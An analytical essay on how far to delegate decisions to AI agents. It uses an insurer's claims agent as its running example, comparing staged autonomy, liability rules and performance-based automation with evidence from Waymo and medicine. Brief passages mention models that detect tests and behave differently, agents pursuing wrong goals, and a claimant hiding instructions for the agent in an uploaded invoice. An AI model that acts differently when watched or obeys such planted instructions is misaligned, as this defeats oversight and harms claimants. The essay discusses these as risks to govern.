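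Another difficulty is that the test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a target success rate, the tester starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. A weak agent that never asks for help would fail alone and might receive a low level, even though nobody would be supervising it in ordinary use.

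### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has published detailed advice for deployers along these lines. IMDA launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. The update added more than ten case studies and new advice on automation bias, on systems of several agents and on agents bought from other companies, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The framework has four parts:

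- **Assess and limit the risks beforehand.** The deployer picks suitable tasks and restricts the agent's tools and permissions.
- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** The deployer divides responsibility among its staff and suppliers, decides which steps need human approval, and regularly audits whether that approval still works.
- **Use technical controls.** The deployer tests the agent before launch, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
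- **Help users act responsibly.** The deployer tells them what the agent can do, trains them, and makes sure they keep the skills to do the work themselves.

GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, followed this advice when it introduced coding agents. It began with its own employees, on low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. During this phase it built central logging and monitoring, tested the system against attacks and made approvals less tiring for staff. It then widened the rollout. GovTech had a starting level and a bounded trial, but Rajah & Tann mention no error rate that the agents had to meet and no event that would have returned them to the first phase.

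Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has a way to narrow permissions after they are granted. By default, its coding agent CodeBuddy needs an engineer's approval to edit files, run commands, use the network or call outside tools. Engineers can approve some commands in advance. But monitoring software runs continuously, and if it flags a command as suspicious, the agent must ask again, even if the engineer approved it in advance. This narrows the permission immediately, without anyone having to admit that granting it was a mistake.

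Singapore's insurers will also have to satisfy their regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). In October 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk that cover every financial institution and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Under the guidelines, institutions should establish clear accountability and match their controls to the risk, including the risk from other companies' AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

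The companion report to the second *Singapore Consensus* states the staged view most explicitly (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The *Consensus* came out of an AI safety conference that Singapore hosted in May 2026, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The last of the report's ten principles for managing agents covers human oversight. It says that because nobody can approve every action in a long chain, people should make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Monitoring, checks on batches of past actions and AI-assisted oversight can cover the rest. Developers should use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

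The principle describes relaxing approval requirements but doesn't explain when a deployer should bring them back. The eighth principle, on interruption, does include steps down (slowing, pausing, isolating and shutting down an agent), but these are mainly for emergencies. If an insurer's agent has refused slightly too many claims for six months, the insurer should take away its authority to refuse claims rather than use an emergency stop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind the way deployers grant and adjust autonomy.

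The companion report also excludes agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals. This is a significant gap for a view that relies on track records. The main report warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A clean trial would prove little about such a model unless the model could not distinguish the trial from ordinary work.

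### A statute for cars

Britain has applied much of this thinking to cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The government must publish safety principles meant to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Matching careful and competent drivers is a higher standard than matching the average driver's record, which includes crashes by drunk or half-asleep drivers.

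An authorisation names the self-driving features and the places and conditions in which they may operate. It could cover only motorways in dry weather, for example. The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw it, so permission can extend to city streets as evidence improves or shrink after a series of crashes. A company must take responsibility for each vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". It must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations.

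Under the Act, responsibility moves with control. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. They still have to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts, and they must stay fit to drive because the car may prompt them to take over. The prompt must allow them time to do so, and once that time is up they are responsible for the driving again. The authorised company must keep the vehicle up to the safety standard and can be fined or ordered to fix the problem if it does not. A licensed operator has to oversee any journey without a user-in-charge, such as one in a driverless taxi.

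In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. So nobody yet knows how readily a minister would withdraw an authorisation from a large carmaker.

The Act gives no immunity to a person who monitors the car for mistakes while it drives, though this might seem the natural middle step. That person is still legally the driver. Elaine Herzberg was killed by a self-driving test car with a safety driver at the wheel, which is a good reason to be wary of the arrangement. A halfway step can be more dangerous than either a human driver or a well-tested machine. Where an agent works fast and rarely errs, supporters of staged autonomy would do better to limit the early stages to low sums and few cases than to rely on a person to monitor it.

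### Earned trust or habit?

People in offices often give an agent more autonomy without requiring it to meet any threshold. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

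The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring. There is some evidence from its own staff's use that the trust is deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

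Other explanations fit the data as well. Some users may just have learned that the setting existed, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions, so the experienced group would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance, either. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

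Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds to the evidence that approval can become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic concedes that manual review "can become habitual". Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so 97% may be close to the right approval rate. But someone who approves nearly everything for months learns that approving is safe, whether or not they have read what they approved.

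Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which the agent proceeds without asking the user about each step, the default on most of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every safety measure it tested. The change may well make coding safer, but it also means that a new customer's agent starts with wide autonomy based on the developer's tests, before it has done any work for that customer. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends the opposite order, in which the agent does some work before it is given wide autonomy.

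Habit probably explains much of the rise, though it may do limited harm in software, where people can test the work. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A claims handler who approves a wrongful refusal gets no error message. If the insurer's handlers become more relaxed about the agent over a year, their confidence is not evidence that it should be given more autonomy.

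### One record for many tasks

Critics object that autonomy isn't a single scale, so it makes little sense to talk of moving an agent up or down. If one agent can pay up to £500 unaided and read every customer's medical notes, while another can pay up to £5,000 but sees only the claim form, it isn't obvious which has more freedom. The difference between adjacent levels can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that makes money alone may be no riskier than one that needs a simple approval first, if the user would approve anyway.

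The usual reply is to keep a separate record for each kind of action, so that ten thousand correct payments for burst pipes would not count towards letting the agent refuse theft claims. This is right, but it leaves less evidence in each record. With three types of claim and three possible decisions (pay, reduce or refuse), the insurer needs nine records, and some will grow very slowly. The insurer may have to accept that the agent never gets past the first stage for rare decisions.

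### Steps that only go up

A more serious worry is that deployers will extend autonomy readily and hardly ever withdraw it. The savings from extending it appear in the next quarter's accounts, and managers soon plan around them. To withdraw it, they have to find claims handlers again, explain the cost and admit that somebody approved the agent too early. Leaving it in place may harm claimants who never complain.

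Supporters can answer this by taking the decision away from the people who would find it awkward. If six errors in a sample automatically suspend the agent, a manager has to argue for switching it back on. Similarly, if a grant ends after 12 months unless someone presents fresh evidence, the people who want to keep it have to make the case. Neither measure helps if the insurer no longer has the staff to take the claims back, so each wider grant should come with a plan for handling the claims that would return to staff if it ended.

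Deployers can still cheat by raising the trigger whenever their error rate gets close to it. A regulator could make this harder by requiring them to report their error rates and any changes to their triggers.

### Captured certifiers

Certification has a poor record when the certifier depends on the company it certifies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bundles of bad mortgages, and the banks selling the bundles paid for the ratings. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. A company that certifies AI agents would face similar pressure, because a developer who expects a strict answer can choose another certifier. A nonprofit that charges no fees would still depend on developers for access to their systems.

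A public body could assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a common levy, and certifiers could publish their test results. These measures would help, but neither would solve the shortage of people who understand agents well and don't work for the companies that make them. A deployer is better protected if it treats a certificate as permission to begin a trial. A certifier tests an agent once, on tasks the certifier has chosen, while the insurer can check the agent's decisions on its own customers' claims every month.

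### What this view advises the insurer

Someone who holds this view might propose a schedule like this one, with figures that the insurer would adjust to its own business:

| Stage | What the agent does without approval | What it needs to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing. It recommends decisions, and handlers decide a random share of claims without seeing its answer | Three months with no more payment errors than the handlers make | |
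| **2** | Pays burst-pipe claims in full, up to £500 | Six months with an error rate of about 1% or less | Six errors in a monthly sample of 200, or one payment to the wrong person |
| **3** | Pays storm and theft claims too, up to £5,000 | A year at that standard for each type of claim, and a separate blind test of refusals | The same triggers, applied to each type of claim |
| **4** | Refuses claims on a few factual grounds, such as a policy that ended before the damage | No further stage planned | One wrongful refusal that leaves a household without heating or water |

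When a handler and the agent disagree in the blind test, a senior colleague should decide who was right without knowing which answer came from the agent. Otherwise the insurer would either count every disagreement as the agent's error or start assuming that the agent is right.

At the fourth stage, this view differs from the one that reserves refusals for people. Supporters of granting autonomy in steps have no objection in principle to letting a proven agent refuse a claim made under a policy that had already ended. Most would leave reductions to handlers for much longer, because reductions involve more judgment. Accusations of fraud would stay with senior staff, because they are too rare for an agent to build a record of handling them.

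An insurer that grants autonomy in steps must still do the legal analysis. In the EU, it needs an exception under Article 22 before the agent pays its first claim alone, and a year of excellent results does not make automation "necessary" for the contract. No step in the schedule covers the claim of the neighbour with the collapsed ceiling.

The insurer's contract with the developer should require notice before any change to the model. A new version would go back to the first stage until it has processed a large set of old claims and completed a shorter live trial. When a trigger suspends the agent, the insurer should also recheck the agent's decisions since the last satisfactory sample, starting with refusals. Someone outside the claims department should decide when to lift a suspension, because by then the department's budget will depend on the agent.

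The hardest test of the schedule is likely to be a major storm, when managers will want to raise the payment limit so that families get money quickly. They may be right, but the claims will also be larger and more unusual than those in the trial, so the insurer should decide before a storm how far the limit may rise and for how many days.

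## The view that those who deploy AI should choose freely and pay for the harm

The staged schedule requires the insurer to produce evidence before each extension of the agent's autonomy. People who hold the third view would drop that requirement and let the insurer have the agent refuse claims from the first day, without a regulator's permission or a handler's approval, as long as the insurer paid for any resulting harm. They argue that the insurer knows its claims, staff and costs far better than any legislator does, and that having to pay in full for its mistakes gives it good reason to use that knowledge.

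This argument holds only if the company pays for all the harm its AI causes. If the insurer keeps the savings while claimants bear some of the losses, it will delegate too much, however well informed it is.

### When an approval step is worth its cost

Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care is the Hand formula, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand used this reasoning in a 1947 American case to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank should have kept someone on board.

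The precaution in that case was a person's presence, so the test applies easily to human approval. Suppose 2% of the refusals made by the insurer's agent are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the household an average of £1,500 on top of the unpaid claim, for things like electric heaters and ruined floors. The expected harm is 2% of £1,500, or £30 per refusal. If a handler can check a refusal for £6, an insurer that skips the check is negligent under the test.

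That assumes the handler catches every error. Shavell's economic version of the test, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it actually prevents. A handler who catches half of the wrong refusals prevents £15 of harm for £6, so the insurer should still require approval. One who catches a tenth prevents only £3, so the insurer should look for a better precaution. If 1% of payments are wrong, by an average of £200, the expected loss is £2 per payment, and a £6 check would cost more than it saves even if it caught every error.

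In theory, strict liability leads to the same precautions. Under this rule a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the insurer would compare the £6 cost of the check with the £15 it would save in compensation. To judge negligence, though, a court has to work out the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of checking, for a technology that may have changed since the decision. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only that the agent's decision caused a loss, and how large the loss was.

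### Careful but excessive delegation

The two rules also differ in how they affect the amount a company does, which economists call its activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of motorists. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so every extra mile adds a little expected harm. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for that harm, so they will take even trips they barely value. Under strict liability they pay for it, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the expected harm it adds.

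Delegation to an AI agent has an activity level too. Suppose the insurer has paid claims under £300 without investigating them, because a handler's time would cost more than it saved. The agent makes investigation cheap, so the insurer starts investigating every small claim, with a handler carefully approving each refusal. This saves the insurer £4 per claim after its own costs, but the errors the handler misses cost honest claimants an average of £5 per claim investigated. A court looking for negligence would examine the care taken over a particular claim and find nothing wrong, so the insurer would keep the £4 and continue investigating. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate claimants for the £5, lose £1 per claim, and go back to paying small claims without investigation.

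Courts could ask whether the insurer should have been investigating small claims at all. Shavell suggests that courts generally don't consider such questions when judging negligence because they would struggle to determine the right amount of an activity.

Most claimants are the insurer's own customers, and Shavell shows that whether competition can protect customers without liability depends on what they know. If diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, they would avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, so it has no reason to improve it. Household insurance looks like the second case, because few buyers could find out how often a particular insurer's agent refuses valid claims. Competition for customers also wouldn't protect the neighbour with the collapsed ceiling, who isn't one of them.

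Strict liability is therefore the better rule for controlling how much a company delegates, with a defence for the company when claimants are careless themselves, such as by ignoring two requests for a photograph. But courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. Handling household claims is plainly not that kind of activity. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would no longer require the activity to be uncommon, since that exempts dangerous activities just because many people engage in them, but he would still require it to be dangerous. The insurer owes valid claims anyway, but it would probably be strictly liable for a household's further losses only if a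 legislature imposed that liability or the insurer promised to accept it.

### Developer or deployer?

Charging one company for harm that another could have prevented more cheaply makes little sense. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970, and lawyers now speak of placing the loss on the cheapest avoider. Shavell points out that the idea assumes one party could have prevented the accident alone.

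With AI agents, the cheapest avoider depends on the error. If the agent misreads a common exclusion clause, the developer can correct the error once for every insurer that uses the product. If the insurer gave the agent last year's policy wording, only the insurer could have noticed. If a claimant hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded invoice, the developer could have trained the agent to ignore them, but the insurer could also have capped what the agent may pay without approval.

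In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) would ask how well each company could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would let people who never chose to deal with the agent claim against both developer and deployer. He would hold deployers to a duty of care rather than strict liability, and that duty would grow with what the developer tells them about the agent. This would also give the developer a reason to improve the agent and explain it properly.

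A deployer could exploit Herbosch's rule by not asking questions, unless courts also counted what it could easily have found out. The rule also loses the main benefit of strict liability, because a careful deployer would again ignore the harm that care doesn't prevent when deciding how much to delegate. The deployer makes that decision, and the developer can do little about it. It is probably better for the deployer to pay the claimant and then recover from the developer whatever part of the loss a faulty model caused.

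Herbosch also favors moderation because AI can benefit people who don't pay for it. Self-driving cars may make roads safer for everyone, and if their makers bear every loss but capture only some of the benefit, they may build too few. He suggests public subsidies or insurance schemes to cover part of the harm. This argument is fair for cars and drug research, but it hardly applies to a claims agent, whose benefits go mostly to the insurer and its customers.

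### Managing software like an employee

An insurer that hires a claims handler has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The handler (the "agent") knows more about each claim than the employer (the "principal") and may want different things. Employers respond with incentives, monitoring and sanctions, but Kolt argues that all three work badly on software.

A bonus for accurate decisions works because the handler wants money, but an AI agent doesn't want money unless someone designs it to. That design would give the agent interests that might conflict with the insurer's. Kolt adds that an AI agent's failures often come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

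Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work fast, and because people must check a system that the company bought to outperform them. A second AI system can do some of the checking, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. Kolt seems too pessimistic about monitoring in the insurer's case, and some of his observations suggest otherwise. AI agents can keep detailed records of what they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with employees. For example, the insurer could give its agent the same claim a hundred times and change one detail each time.

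An employee may fear dismissal, a fine, prison or disgrace, but there is no reason to expect these threats to deter software. The insurer can switch the agent off, but may by then depend on it.

The law therefore has to aim its sanctions at companies and managers, who do respond to them. Traditional agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, could undermine this because it tends to make principals less liable for agents they control less. Kolt warns that companies could then escape liability by failing to control their AI. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay proposing that courts adapt agency law case by case, avoids most of this problem by treating AI agents as tools and holding users responsible for what the agents do. But it makes an exception for an agent that "wildly violates" the scope of its task. An insurer could exploit this exception by giving an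 agent narrow instructions but broad permissions. It would be safer to hold the insurer responsible for anything the agent's permissions allowed.

### What an underwriter would charge

The household insurer would itself buy liability insurance from another company, which I will call the underwriter. In the earlier example, the agent's 10,000 refusals cause £300,000 of expected harm a year without approval and £150,000 with it. If the insurer were liable for all of this harm, an underwriter who knew these figures would charge at least £150,000 more to cover the version without approval. The approval step costs £60,000, so the insurer would keep it without a regulator having to require it.

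This works only if the underwriter can see how the insurer runs the agent. Shavell shows that a fully insured company will still take the right precautions if its premium reflects them. If the underwriter can't observe them, insurance weakens the company's reason to be careful, and the best policy covers only part of each loss. AI agents should be easier to observe than most insured risks. An underwriter could ask for the permission settings, the log of decisions made without approval and the monthly error sample, and could cancel the cover if the insurer widened the agent's permissions without notice.

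Insurers also need data to set prices, and an agent's record becomes less useful each time its model changes. Many losses may also occur at once. Burglaries in different towns are mostly independent, but if thirty insurers use the same model, one bad update could bring claims from all thirty in a week. Some underwriters would rather not cover such risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A refusal to insure an agent might mean that it is dangerous, or only that insurers lack the data to price the risk.

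### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects precautions. Suppose a start-up with £2 million runs an agent capable of causing £50 million of harm, and a £100,000 precaution would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent £500,000 of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the start-up only £20,000, so the start-up wouldn't pay for it.

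A negligence rule sometimes does better here. If the company had £6 million, the precaution would save it £60,000 under strict liability, still too little to justify taking it. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the company from liability altogether, which is worth £120,000 (2% of £6 million), so it would take the precaution.

Companies like this have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Many supporters of liability therefore want to make insurance compulsory. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil proposing that AI companies carry more insurance as their models' potentially dangerous capabilities grow. Shavell finds compulsory insurance most attractive where underwriters can observe a company's precautions. Where they can't, it may make companies even less careful. Lawmakers could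 instead require a minimum level of assets, but that would shut out some small firms whose products do more good than harm. They could also make a richer company, such as the insurer that hired the start-up, liable for the start-up's mistakes.

### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose the agent wrongly reduces 5,000 payments by £80 each. The claimants lose £400,000 in total, but hardly anyone will go to court over £80. Litigation is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive.

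One answer is to raise damages in line with the chance of escaping them. If only 250 of the 5,000 claimants complain, the insurer would owe each complainant twenty times £80, or £1,600, and its total bill would again be £400,000. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which go beyond the actual loss. A court would have to know what share of the victims came forward. Often it can only guess, but here an audit of a random sample of reduced claims would give a decent estimate. Since £1,600 for an £80 loss would also attract weak complaints, the insurer could pay most of it as a fine. Better still, the court could order the insurer to find the other 4,750 claimants and pay them.

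### Losses that money cannot repair

Damages can't compensate an elderly claimant who dies in an unheated house, though her family may receive them. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI also can't feasibly be compensated, because it lies in catastrophes, up to human extinction. Weil proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for such risks in advance, when a smaller accident reaches court. Suppose an accident kills ten people, and the conduct behind it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. That larger risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, so a developer who paid damages only for the ten would not pay for most of the risk it created.

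But nobody could prove to a court that the chance was one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. Weil also concedes that developers might eliminate the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but the court would find that extent hard to estimate too. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that American law would also have to change, because it requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages.

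*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives liability the leading role, while the work it responds to would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Relying chiefly on damages seems reckless for harms that nobody could ever pay for.

### Slow courts

A lawsuit can take years, and a developer may replace its model every few months. By the time a court ruled that the insurer had delegated too much, the agent would have been replaced, and the managers who approved it might have left. Supporters reply that liability works mostly by anticipation, because a company takes care when it expects to pay for harm. An underwriter can also raise the premium at the next renewal without waiting for a judgment.

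The reply is convincing where companies know what the law requires. But Shavell finds that companies tend to take too much care when they can't predict what a court will consider reasonable. Handlers might then spend years approving harmless payments. Strict liability removes that uncertainty but not the delay.

### What this view advises the insurer

The insurer should first make its claims department pay for harm that its accounts would otherwise omit. Every month, senior staff could re-decide a random sample of refusals and reductions, estimate what the errors cost claimants across the whole caseload, and charge that sum to the department's budget, whether or not anyone had complained. The department could then choose the agent's level of autonomy. It should keep the approval step while this costs £6 per refusal and prevents £15 of harm. If a better model cut the rate of wrong refusals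 from 2% to 0.2%, the same step would prevent only £1.50 of harm, and the department could drop it.

Claimants should be promised compensation for the further losses that a wrong refusal causes, and they should not have to prove carelessness to get it. The neighbour should be promised the same, since she had no say in who would decide her claim.

Before launch, the insurer should ask its underwriter for two quotes, one with human approval of refusals and one without, and check that its existing policy doesn't exclude decisions made by AI. It should also check that it can recover losses from the developer when a fault in the model causes them, and that the developer has the money or insurance to pay.

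After a storm, this view might favour more autonomy than the staged schedule allows, because waiting also does harm. If families would spend six weeks without heating before a handler reached their files, the agent's errors could easily harm them less than the delay would. The harm from a false accusation of fraud is much harder to estimate. The person accused may struggle to buy insurance for years, and the insurer's estimate of that harm could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the insurer should leave accusations to senior staff.

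In the EU, an insurer that makes an automated decision prohibited by Article 22 breaks the law even if it compensates the claimants. Supporters of this view would like to change that rule, but for now the insurer can choose freely only among the arrangements that the law permits.

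## The view that AI should decide wherever it does better than people

The fourth view is that an AI system should take over a job if it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people who do it now, and that anyone who wants to keep a person in charge should have to justify the extra harm. Those who want people to keep the important decisions, or to grant autonomy in steps, instead start with a human decision-maker and ask what would justify a change.

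### What withholding autonomy costs

Suppose the insurer's handlers wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims and the agent would wrongly refuse 1%. On 10,000 valid claims a year, keeping the handlers leaves 200 more households unpaid. Hardly anyone would think of those 200 as victims of a decision about AI, because the insurer changed nothing, but one family that the agent left without heating could easily make the news.

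Waymo's driverless taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week in several American cities. The company estimates that they prevent one crash causing serious injury or death every eight days, compared with human drivers covering the same distance. At that rate, a regulator who kept the cars off the road for a year would allow about 45 more such crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

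The figure of 45 assumes that people would otherwise have driven those miles themselves. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The extra driving alone wouldn't cancel the benefit. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so its cars would have to drive more than five times as far to be in as many. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train is probably no safer in a taxi, with or without a driver, and the city gets more traffic.

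### A bias towards existing practice

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that legislators insist on human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, even if machines do better there. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety drivers in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it. A New York bill would have required a person to make the final decision when employers used algorithms to choose whom to hire. Lobel finds almost no laws that require a company or public body to automate when that would be safer.

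Lobel blames this partly on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what is already in place, and on loss aversion, which makes people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People also overrate their own performance. She quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's prediction that for driverless cars, "being a lot safer than people is not going to be enough".

Her remedy is to compare the machine with the person on six points: current performance, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain a decision, how easily others can detect its failures, how fast it is likely to improve, and who is liable. Where the machine does better, she thinks people should sometimes have a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it. In some cases, she would even prohibit human intervention.

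Lobel's favourite precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. This is a good example of requiring automation for safety, but a weaker example of removing people, because the autopilot holds an altitude that people have chosen, and the pilots remain in their seats and can switch it off. She also cites the statistic that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. Automation wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those, since a machine can make its own mistakes.

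She is right that anyone assessing the insurer's agent should ask how often the handlers get claims wrong. But it is reasonable to require good evidence before a change, because courts, regulators and complaints staff have spent decades learning how claims handlers fail and know much less about how agents do. That difference in knowledge is no reason to ignore the evidence once it arrives.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

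The law professor Aziz Huq considers several arguments for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the quality of official reasoning, and concludes that none of them supports it. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

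In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the claims the agent rates 90% likely to be valid, about 90% should turn out to be valid, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is easy to test on old claims, but it isn't enough. If 95% of claims are valid, an agent that scored every claim 95% would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A right worth having would also require the agent to tell valid claims from invalid ones at least as well as the handlers can.

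The right also changes the purpose of a complaint. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* points out that individual appeals can increase errors. If the parents who contest their children's low grades are wealthy, and those grades were correct, soft-hearted reviewers who raise the grades will make the results less accurate. Reviewers should therefore use complaints to examine how the whole tool performs and whether it can improve.

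For the insurer, that would mean giving a court or regulator the results for thousands of claims, but this would help future claimants more than the current one. A household whose claim the agent wrongly refused still needs someone to reopen it, even if the agent is right 99% of the time.

### The evidence from driverless cars

Waymo's own researchers published the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat into eleven types and compared the results with police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

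Waymo has continued the comparison with the same benchmarks, and by June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction varied a good deal by type:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
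|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be roughly 74% lower.

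*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the account of every incident from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have done so in only 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes in that 22%, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

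The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one over 50 million miles, so the difference could easily be luck.

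Empty cars complicate the injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no one in them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

Whether AI drives better also depends on whom it is compared with. Teoh and colleagues note that beating the average human record does not make a car "safe", and their study did not compare Waymo with the careful and competent driver described in Britain's statute. Crash counts also omit recent incidents, listed by Streetsblog, in which driverless cars blocked emergency vehicles or drove past school buses.

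None of this overturns the main finding that Waymo's cars crash much less than people driving on the same sort of streets, but that finding applies only to Waymo. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system also designed to drive without supervision, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times every thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. A law that allowed "driverless cars" in general because of Waymo's record would also allow cars running Autoware.Universe.

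### The evidence from medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system directs several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question the patient, order tests and argue about the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in the study, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

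The physicians could look things up, which makes the comparison fairer. But *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, points out that specialists or a whole team would normally handle the very hard cases, and that Microsoft did not test any specialists. The emergency cases are therefore better evidence about everyday care. The report adds that MAI-DxO's costs were between a third and half of the physicians', and that much of its accuracy came from the underlying models, so it should improve as they do.

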